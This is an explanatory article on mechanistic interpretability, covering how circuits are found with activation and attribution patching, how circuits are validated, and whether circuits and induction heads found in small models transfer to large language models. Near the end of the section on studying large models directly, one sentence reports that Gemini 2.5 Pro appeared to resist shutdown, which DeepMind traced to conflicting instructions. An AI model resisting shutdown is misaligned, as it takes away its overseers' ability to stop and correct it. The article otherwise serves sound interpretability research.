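# Whether circuit analyses of small models transfer to large language models

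## How circuits are found in language models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, based on its internal parts. One of its main methods is circuit analysis, in which researchers pick a narrow task that a language model performs, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, and search for the small set of internal parts that performs it. Most of the detailed accounts describe small models, so it matters whether these accounts also hold for the far larger models in wide use. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that lessons from toy models carry over to the largest ones if circuits recur across models, and that otherwise researchers have to interpret every model and every task separately.

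### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and became the standard model for circuit research.

Each layer holds several attention heads and one MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Both kinds of component read from a running vector at each position, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. In symbols, the stream after layer *l* is

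h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where a(l) is the combined output of that layer's heads and f(l) the output of its MLP. Nothing overwrites the stream. A later component can cancel an earlier one only by adding its negative.

Much of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which also showed that an attention head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices compare the current position with each earlier one to determine how much attention each receives. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions and in what form it writes the result. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but write different results.

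After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the final stream is a sum and the multiplication is linear, each logit is nearly a sum too, with one term from the original token, one from each head and one from each MLP. The sum is not exact because a normalisation step rescales the stream just before the unembedding, and the scale depends on all the components together. Additivity also holds only for this last step, because a late head's contribution still depends in complicated ways on what earlier components wrote.

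### What a circuit is

One can draw a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is enough to produce the model's behaviour on a given task.

Researchers disagree about how small the subset has to be. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a circuit as the minimal such subgraph, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, observe that published work typically does not claim to have found the smallest one. A task may not have a single circuit, so the phrase "the circuit" should not be taken too literally. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models, varying how common the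 copied words were. The circuits differed in their edges, but tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things.

In circuit research, a task is a set of prompts plus a number that measures success. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure, decide how finely to divide the model, and then run repeated experiments to remove the parts the behaviour does not need. The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. It is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it partly because it can also reveal components that push against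 the right answer.

### Reading off and removing components

Direct logit attribution, the technique that needs the least compute, uses the near-sum. Researchers multiply one head's output at the final position by the unembedding matrix to see how much the head adds to the right answer and how much to the wrong one. A single ordinary run of the model supplies the outputs of all the heads, so the compute needed grows only with the compute needed to run the model. But the method measures only direct effects, so a head that works by influencing a later head can score close to zero. Rai and colleagues also caution that projections of this kind are correlational evidence. They show what a component writes but don't prove that the model relies on it.

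Ablation supplies causal evidence. Researchers remove a component's contribution and watch what happens to the output. They have three common ways of doing so:

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may depend on the usual average, so the model can break for reasons unrelated to the task.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This erases what varies across the set and keeps what is constant.
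- **Resampling ablation** substitutes the component's output on one other input. It guards against averages that never occur in practice: if a head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where the head itself never goes.

The choice of ablation method changes what counts as part of the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that when a sentence should end in a name, a circuit found under zero ablation has to include the components that signal that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select which name. With either method, testing every component takes at least one run per component, and larger models need more runs and more compute per run.

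### Activation patching, with an example

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different, carefully matched input. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which differs in one respect that changes the answer.
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but swap in a single component's saved output from the other, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal.

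Putting a component's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting its corrupted output into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave a drink to" instead, so the answer becomes "John". The logits below are invented.

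| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | +3.0 |
| Corrupted | 12.5 | 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output | 13.2 | 13.7 | −0.5 |
| Clean, with the same head's corrupted output | 14.8 | 12.2 | +2.6 |

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 5.0. Restoring the head moves the difference from −2.0 to −0.5, which recovers 1.5 / 5.0, or 30 per cent, of the behaviour. Breaking the same head in the clean run removes only 0.4 / 5.0, or 8 per cent.

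Both figures can be right. Heimersheim and Nanda explain such gaps by analogy with logic gates. If either of two heads can do a job, restoring one helps, but breaking one does little because the other still works. If the job needs both heads, breaking one does damage, but restoring only one does little. Real models contain backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, so noising can make an important head look minor. A late component's clean output already includes the results of everything that fed it, so the 30 per cent figure does not mean that the head performs 30 per cent of the computation. The shares of different heads also need not add up to 100 per cent.

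The result also depends on which two prompts are compared. If the original sentence is about where the Colosseum is, patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds those that track the language. Patching does not find components that respond identically to both prompts.

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching lets the changed output reach only a chosen destination, so it can distinguish a head that acts on the model's output directly from one that acts through an intermediary. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it to work backwards through GPT-2 small on the name task. They first found the heads that write to the output, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input.

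### What it costs, and the gradient shortcut

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so one patching sweep over its components takes 156 runs per pair of prompts. The model has 32,491 edges by Hanna and colleagues' count, which treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the shape of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, has about 1.6 million edges. Each run of that model also takes some 65 times as much computation, so patching every edge would take roughly 3,000 times as much as in GPT-2 small. Finer divisions require even more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The number of complete paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers.

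The ACDC algorithm, by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search for circuits. It works back from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. On a task about completing year ranges, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Automation saves labour, but ACDC still has to run the model again for each edge it tries.

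The way round this is to estimate the effect of a patch instead of performing it. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using the gradient, which says how fast the success measure *M* changes as a component's output *a* changes:

estimated effect = (a corrupted − a clean) · ∂M/∂a

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the method to the edges between components, a variant known as edge attribution patching. The number of passes doesn't grow with model size, but each pass takes more compute in a larger model.

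The method is less accurate than measuring each effect directly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), even though the method recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. It seems the estimates can rank edges well enough even when they measure the effects poorly. They are inaccurate where the gradient is flat at the starting point, such as when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, and where direct and indirect effects almost cancel. Hanna and colleagues reduced the flat-gradient problem by averaging gradients at five points between the corrupted and clean inputs, a variant called EAP-IG.

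In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to how the network downstream of the patch responds. Their second-order correction cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated that integrated gradients, the established alternative, takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters and more. Kramár and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise, which is to screen everything with gradients and then run actual patches on the short list. Even so, claims about circuits in large models tend to rely more on approximation than claims about small ones, which matters when the two appear to disagree.

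### Testing a proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria that later work has adopted in whole or in part. Here, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *F*(*X*) is the average logit difference when everything outside the set *X* is ablated.

Faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on the task remains when everything outside the circuit is disrupted. On the name task, the full GPT-2 small model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance.

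If a model has two parallel routes to an answer, a circuit containing only one of them can pass the faithfulness test while leaving out half the mechanism. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both: for every set of components *K* inside the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. Checking every set is infeasible. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for large gaps found one of 3.09, most of the original 3.56.

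Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other components such that removing both *v* and *K* gives clearly different performance from removing *K* alone. Every head in the name circuit passed this test, though for some the effect was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Few later studies run the completeness test, because it is complicated and resource-intensive. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give this reason for relying on faithfulness in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. But faithfulness scores depend heavily on how they are measured. When Miller and colleagues re-scored the name circuit by ablating edges instead of whole components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, and scores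 on individual prompts varied enormously. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, could inflate its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Scores of 87 per cent in one model and 80 per cent in another are comparable only if the researchers disrupted the rest of each model in the same way.

### Why the field began with tiny models

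Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Their stated aim was to find simple algorithmic patterns, motifs or frameworks that researchers could later apply to larger and more complex models. Models with one layer of attention were small enough to analyze unusually directly, by multiplying out the weights and writing the model as a sum of separate paths, each a table linking input tokens to output tokens. Even in these models, one such table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. They left out MLPs largely because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness of the work.

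Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models, where attention heads can build on one another. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Elhage and colleagues expected both the idea and the mathematics to remain at least partly relevant in much larger models, but thought full reverse engineering was a very long way off. Wang and colleagues later defended the close study of a single small model by comparing it to biology, where research on one model organism often leads to discoveries that apply well beyond its species.

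The models that recur in this literature span several orders of magnitude:

| Model | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only toys | very few | 1–2 |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 |
| Pythia, an open family built for research | 70 million to 12 billion | 6–36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 |

The lower rows of the table have less coverage. Tigges and colleagues measured task performance in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in those with up to 2.8 billion because of the computing required.

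## What would count as the same circuit, and the main views on transfer

When researchers report that a circuit "transfers" from a small model to a larger one, they can mean at least five different things. Some of these claims are much weaker than others, so two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the circuit transferred.

### Five senses of sameness

| Claim | What has to match in the two models | What work remains in the larger model |
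|---|---|---|
| Same heads | Heads at matching positions do the same jobs | Almost none |
| Same head types | Heads with the same functions exist, wherever they sit | Finding out which of them the task uses and how they connect |
| Same algorithm | The steps are the same, and each depends on the same earlier steps | Locating the components that carry out each step |
| Same motifs | Small patterns of computation recur, in new arrangements | Working out the whole circuit from familiar pieces |
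| Same methods | Patching, ablation and the other tools still give usable results | Everything except inventing the tools |

The claim about identical heads is the easiest to refute. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary, and renumbering them along with their weights would not change the model's behavior. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore sees no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in two models, even if the models share an architecture and training data.

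Trott also tested a looser version of the claim, that heads of one kind sit at a similar depth, using heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. The test covered four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with different random seeds. These heads appeared at about the same time across runs and models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but at different depths. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Still, if position varies this much between runs of the same small model, a mismatch in position between a small model and a large one is weak evidence that their circuits differ. The claim makes most sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because they start from the same weights.

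Head types are defined by what the heads do, so their numbering doesn't matter. But a model can contain heads of a given type without relying on them for the task being studied. The number of heads that together perform a function also varies. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a billion-parameter model that uses two heads for induction and another that uses six or more.

A claim that two models use the same algorithm also covers how the steps depend on each other. Two models might both have heads that detect repeated names and heads that copy names, but the copying heads might rely on the detectors in only one of them. The difficulty is deciding how detailed the description of the algorithm should be. "Find the right name and output it" fits any model that gets the answer, so the description must be detailed enough that it could be wrong. For the name task, a suitable description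 would be that the model detects which name occurs twice, passes on a signal to avoid it, and copies the remaining name.

The word "motif" comes from systems biology, where it means a pattern that recurs in complex networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) brought it into the study of neural networks. In one of their examples, an image model has parallel pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which later neurons merge into a detector for both. Language models have motifs too. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that heads that detect repetition in GPT-2 medium steer heads that copy, both on the name task and on a task about the colours of objects. The signal marks what to avoid on the name task and what to pick on the colour task.

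The weakest claim is only that the methods transfer. Xu (2026) reached this conclusion in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* after applying one search procedure to three models from different training pipelines. The procedure carried over, but the circuits it found did not.

### Why counting shared heads misleads

Comparing components can give the wrong answer about whether two circuits are the same, even though it looks objective. Suppose, as an invented example, that models A and B each have 12 layers of 12 heads, were trained on the same text with different random seeds, and perform the name task equally well. Patching picks out six heads in model A and seven in model B. The label "4.7" means head 7 in layer 4.

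| Step | Heads in model A | Heads in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the name that occurs twice | 2.1, 4.7 | 3.5, 4.7 |
| Send a signal to avoid that name | 6.2, 7.9 | 7.0, 8.3 |
| Copy the other name to the output | 9.4, 10.8 | 9.2, 10.8, 11.6 |

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard score, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 2 / (6 + 7 − 2) = 2/11 ≈ 0.18.

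If path patching shows that in both models the copying heads depend on the signalling heads, and the signalling heads depend on the detectors, then the two circuits have the same steps and the same links between them. A Jaccard score computed on steps or links would then be 1, even though the score of 0.18 suggests that the circuits are mostly different.

Even the score of 0.18 depends on how the heads happen to be numbered. Renumbering two heads of model A, one in layer 4 and one in layer 10, would lower it to 0. Renumbering its heads in layers 7 and 9 instead, to match those of model B, would raise it to 4/9, or 0.44. Neither change affects what the model computes. If the models have different shapes, such as one with 144 heads and another with 1,024, a researcher has to invent a rule for matching heads before calculating a score.

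The score can also be high when two models' circuits work differently. A third model could use the same six heads as model A, for a perfect score of 1, even though its heads 6.2 and 7.9 signal which name to copy instead of which to avoid.

Scores from real models are also hard to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two automated search methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task in the same model, the two methods' circuits overlapped less (average Jaccard score 0.23) than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56).

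Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLP blocks that seem to serve almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, these blocks make up about 4 per cent of the components but as much as 41 per cent of a circuit. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. When Li and Subramani repeated the search on individual MLP neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. An overlap score between a small model and a large one therefore needs at least two baselines, the overlap between unrelated tasks and the agreement between two methods.

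Merullo and colleagues found a similar puzzle within the GPT-2 family. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for the name task were also among the ten most important for the colour task. In the larger GPT-2 XL, the two sets of ten had no heads in common, although several heads performed the same function on both tasks.

### Measuring sameness without matching heads

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for whether two models use the same algorithm that doesn't require matching their heads or describing the algorithm. They first make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which should change the model's internal representations but not its mechanism for the task. They then check whether two variants of one model resemble each other more closely than one of them resembles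 a variant of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 when it happens half the time and 0 when it always happens.

To calibrate the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score reflects broad resemblance as well as identity. On the name task, congruity averaged at least 0.73 within each of the two families tested, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were equivalent on this test, and Sun and Toneva conclude that interpreting the smaller one would be enough.

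That conclusion is somewhat premature. Making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so the test depends on the circuit searches it might otherwise replace. Models in one family also share training data, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to how they choose a name.

Researchers can also compare circuits by their features. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) describes pairs of large vision models in which a few hundred features common to both circuits preserved 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in each model. But researchers need to align features before comparing them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that different training runs of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70M learn the same features, but with the whole activation space rotated. A researcher who compared the raw directions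 would wrongly conclude that the runs had learned different features.

Four broad views about transfer run through this literature. They are not camps, and several papers supply arguments for more than one.

### Algorithms carry over even where heads differ

The optimistic view comes from the universality claim of Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." It was the third of three claims they called deliberately speculative, after the claims that networks consist of understandable features and that the connections between features form understandable circuits. Their evidence for universality came from image models, and they described it as anecdotal. For example, they found neurons that detect curves in four architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They suspected that the claim was true but could not say whether it held for most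 features or only for a few low-level visual ones.

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. They compared the second case to biology in a world where every species had cells with completely different organelles, so that studying cells in general might make little sense. They also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others don't.

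Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the claim. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share common principles but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily. To test both, they trained small networks on group composition. In one version, the network receives two shuffles of five objects, *a* and *b*, and must output the single shuffle *ab* that has the same effect as doing both.

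Every network they examined learned the same algorithm. It turns each shuffle into a matrix ρ, multiplies the matrices, and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If *c* is the right answer the product is the identity matrix, for which the trace is as large as it can be. But mathematics offers several sets of matrices that would work, known as irreducible representations. For shuffles of five objects there are six besides the trivial one, and the network they studied most closely used two. Which sets a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied with the random seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues took this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

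For language models, optimists about transfer cite Merullo and colleagues, who reproduced GPT-2 small's name circuit in GPT-2 medium, and Tigges and colleagues, who found similar algorithms in Pythia models of different sizes. They argue that models trained to predict similar text face the same problems, and that for many of those problems training reliably arrives at one solution, even if the heads that carry it out vary by chance. If so, a small model that performs such a task well has already found the solution that the large one uses.

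The strongest evidence against transfer would be that a small and a large model from the same family, trained on the same text, both perform a task well but use different algorithms. Differences between families are also evidence, but weaker, because architecture and data vary along with size. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) reports that models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers in one consistent way within the Qwen family and in qualitatively different ways outside it.

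### Only motifs carry over

A more modest position is that researchers can reuse what they learn about a circuit's components, but not about how those components are combined. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif helps researchers begin to understand every network where it occurs. The results of Chughtai and colleagues can also be read this way. They concluded that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand how others behave, and weak universality leaves open whether the shared "principles" are whole algorithms or just building blocks.

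On this view, every transformer has the same few operations to work with, so certain small combinations of them are useful in almost every model. Examples are copying from an earlier position and marking a position for a later head to find. These combinations can be assembled in many ways to solve a given task, and the solution a model learns depends on its data, its architecture and chance. Small-model research would therefore produce a catalogue of parts. Someone analysing a new model would still have to trace its circuit from the beginning, but would recognise many of the parts.

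This view would prove too cautious if whole circuits kept reappearing with the same connections in unrelated families. A more serious problem would be if the catalogue failed because heads that look like familiar parts contributed nothing in large models. Xu found an apparent case in Pythia 1B, but the heads evidently did contribute, and ablating them alone had missed it. Ablating the five heads that looked most like name copiers did not reduce accuracy, but ablating them together with a second group of heads cut accuracy by 53 percentage points, compared with 33 for the second group alone.

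### Small-model circuits are a poor guide

Sceptics first point to how researchers chose their tasks. Tigges and colleagues picked four because they were simple and feasible even for small models, and any task with a known circuit in GPT-2 small is likewise one that a small model can do. Such tasks may well be the ones with a single obvious solution. If so, much of the evidence for transfer comes from the cases where one would most expect it. Tigges and colleagues themselves consider it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends.

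Size is the other part of the argument. Merullo and colleagues note that larger models have more paths from input to output, so different tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads. With spare heads, a model may also reach one answer by parallel routes, so an identified circuit may be incomplete. Large models also have abilities that small ones lack, and no small-model circuit exists for those. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team did not count toy models or GPT-2 small among what it calls robustly useful settings, because it considers them so far from frontier models that researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise."

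Cammarata describes a possible case of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In *Zoom In*, Cammarata and colleagues showed a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature across neurons for dogs. They called this packing of unrelated features into the same neurons superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread that circuit, and attributes the jumbled features in the model's later layers to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. This explanation is a working hypothesis, and the example concerns an old design more than a small one, but it shows that a conclusion drawn from one convenient model can shape much of the field.

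The argument from task choice shows that nobody has tested transfer where it matters most, but it does not show that transfer fails there. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be finding that a task only large models can perform uses a circuit made of known parts, connected as one would expect from work on small models.

### Researchers can study large models directly

Some researchers think the question of transfer now matters much less. They believe that scalable, more automated techniques that can interpret the models of real interest exist or soon will, and that people need to know how the particular model being deployed works. Chughtai and colleagues had already written in 2023 that the field should shift towards such techniques if universality fails.

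Cammarata makes the strongest claim of this kind, that researchers can already read the neurons of very large language models without first breaking them into other units. In a preliminary audit of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron units counted have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing". Knowing what makes a neuron respond is also only a first step towards knowing how a circuit uses that response.

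The DeepMind team reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, recommending the simplest method that works on current models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, the team did not need a circuit analysis to explain why. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools make generalisation unnecessary and gives two replies. First, saying what makes two models alike or different is itself a measure of progress in understanding them. Second, researchers with automated analyses of thousands of models would need a common vocabulary to make sense of the results. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had raised the more practical problem that researchers who study only a handful of important models have to hope that those models "stop changing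 every year."

Studying large models directly would lose most of its appeal if the explanations looked convincing but failed causal tests, or if different methods gave different answers. Li and Subramani's score of 0.23 between two search methods is a warning, since they obtained it on models with only 2 to 4 billion parameters. If methods do disagree on large models, knowledge from small models, where exhaustive checks are feasible, becomes more valuable again.

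### Where the views part

People who hold these views would give different answers to nine questions of fact:

1. Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models, meaning their ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt? If so, the best-known motif from two-layer models still matters at full size.
2. Does the name circuit of GPT-2 small reappear in larger models with the same steps and dependencies, or only with the same types of head?
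3. Do larger models recall facts in the same way as smaller ones?
4. Does the addition algorithm that researchers found in toy models also appear in language models, which learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text?
5. Do mechanisms become more redundant, or spread across more components, as models grow? Sceptics expect both.
6. Which head types recur across model families, and which circuits do not? Frequent recurrence of the types without the circuits would favour the view that only motifs carry over.
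7. Do the methods still work on models with tens of billions of parameters? Direct study depends on it.
8. When researchers trace circuits in a production model, one that a company offers to the public, how much of what they find is familiar from small models?
9. Do large models have mechanisms that small models lack altogether, or do they mostly combine the same ones in longer chains?

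## Do induction heads explain in-context learning in large models?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found these heads in two-layer models. Later evidence supports the proposal for one meaning of "in-context learning" but mostly contradicts it for the more familiar one.

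### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

Take a text in which token A is followed by token B, and A then appears again: A B … A. If A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley", a good guess for the next token is "Dursley". Two heads in different layers produce that guess:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. At the position of B, it writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was A.
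2. In a later layer, the induction head compares a query from the current position, the second A, with a key from every earlier position. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so each key represents the token before that position. The key at B therefore matches.
3. The induction head attends to B, copies it to the current position and raises its logit.

A single head cannot do this, because its attention to a position would depend only on the token there and the current token. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads. If nothing earlier matches, an induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. The procedure doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on random tokens in an order the model has never seen.

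Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens, since the weights of models with MLPs are too hard to analyse directly. A head qualifies if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence ("prefix matching") and raises the logit of the token it attends to ("copying"). This definition doesn't specify how the head finds that token. GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which a head in an earlier layer copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head moves that position forward by one. Two models can therefore both have induction heads that use different algorithms.

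### The case for induction heads at every size

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including small ones with one to six layers and a full-scale series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They suggested that large models contain a fuzzy version of the circuit that, rather than copying literally, finds earlier text similar to the current token and predicts something similar to what followed it.

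"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. (A nat is a unit of loss, and reducing loss by 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window, which for a large model is the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. Afterwards, models were much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley".

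Transformers trained on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before go through a similar jump. According to *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, they first treat all tokens as equally likely, then rely on how often each token has occurred, and then switch rapidly to tracking which token follows which.

The timing alone is weak evidence. Models might be learning at that point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one:

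new k(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1),

where *j* is the position and the model learns α. A head with this "smeared key" doesn't need a previous-token head. As they predicted, one-layer models now developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence was much weaker for large models:

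| Line of evidence | Models with up to six layers | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational, 200 snapshots of training | Correlational, about 15 snapshots |
| Smeared keys shift in-context learning | Interventional | Weak, by inference from one- and two-layer models |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal, though only suggestive about the majority in models with MLPs | None |
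| The heads also do more abstract matching | None | A few examples |
| The weights explain the behaviour | Yes, without MLPs | Partly, by inference |
| Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | Not applicable | Analogy |

The missing ablations would have been expensive. A full set costs roughly *N* to the power 1.33 for a model with *N* parameters.

The examples of abstract matching are striking, however. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passes the random-token test and also helps to translate, by attending to the English or French word whose German translation should come next. Another recognises patterns such as a month followed by an animal, and puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. These examples show what induction heads can do at that size, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues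 called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They also described the most compelling alternative, which is that larger models have room for other combinations of heads that might form in the same window of training and together matter more than induction heads.

### Two measures with one name

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task followed by a new question, and performance is measured by accuracy. Olsson and colleagues chose loss on later tokens because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recommend calling this measure the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot learning.

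A mechanism can matter for predicting later tokens in a text but not for learning a task from examples in the prompt. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so literal copying lowers the loss on later tokens. But copying can't complete the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", because the answer, "slow", does not appear in it. An induction head that matches the arrow will attend to "cold" and "small", which are both wrong. The model has to infer the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to "fast".

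The token-loss difference also misses anything that helps equally at both positions. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and an ablation adds 0.3 at every position. The losses rise to 3.3 and 2.9, so the model is worse, but the difference is still 0.4. The difference can even grow when a model gets worse. In small models, ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase it, apparently because context could then help with tokens that the model would otherwise have predicted without context.

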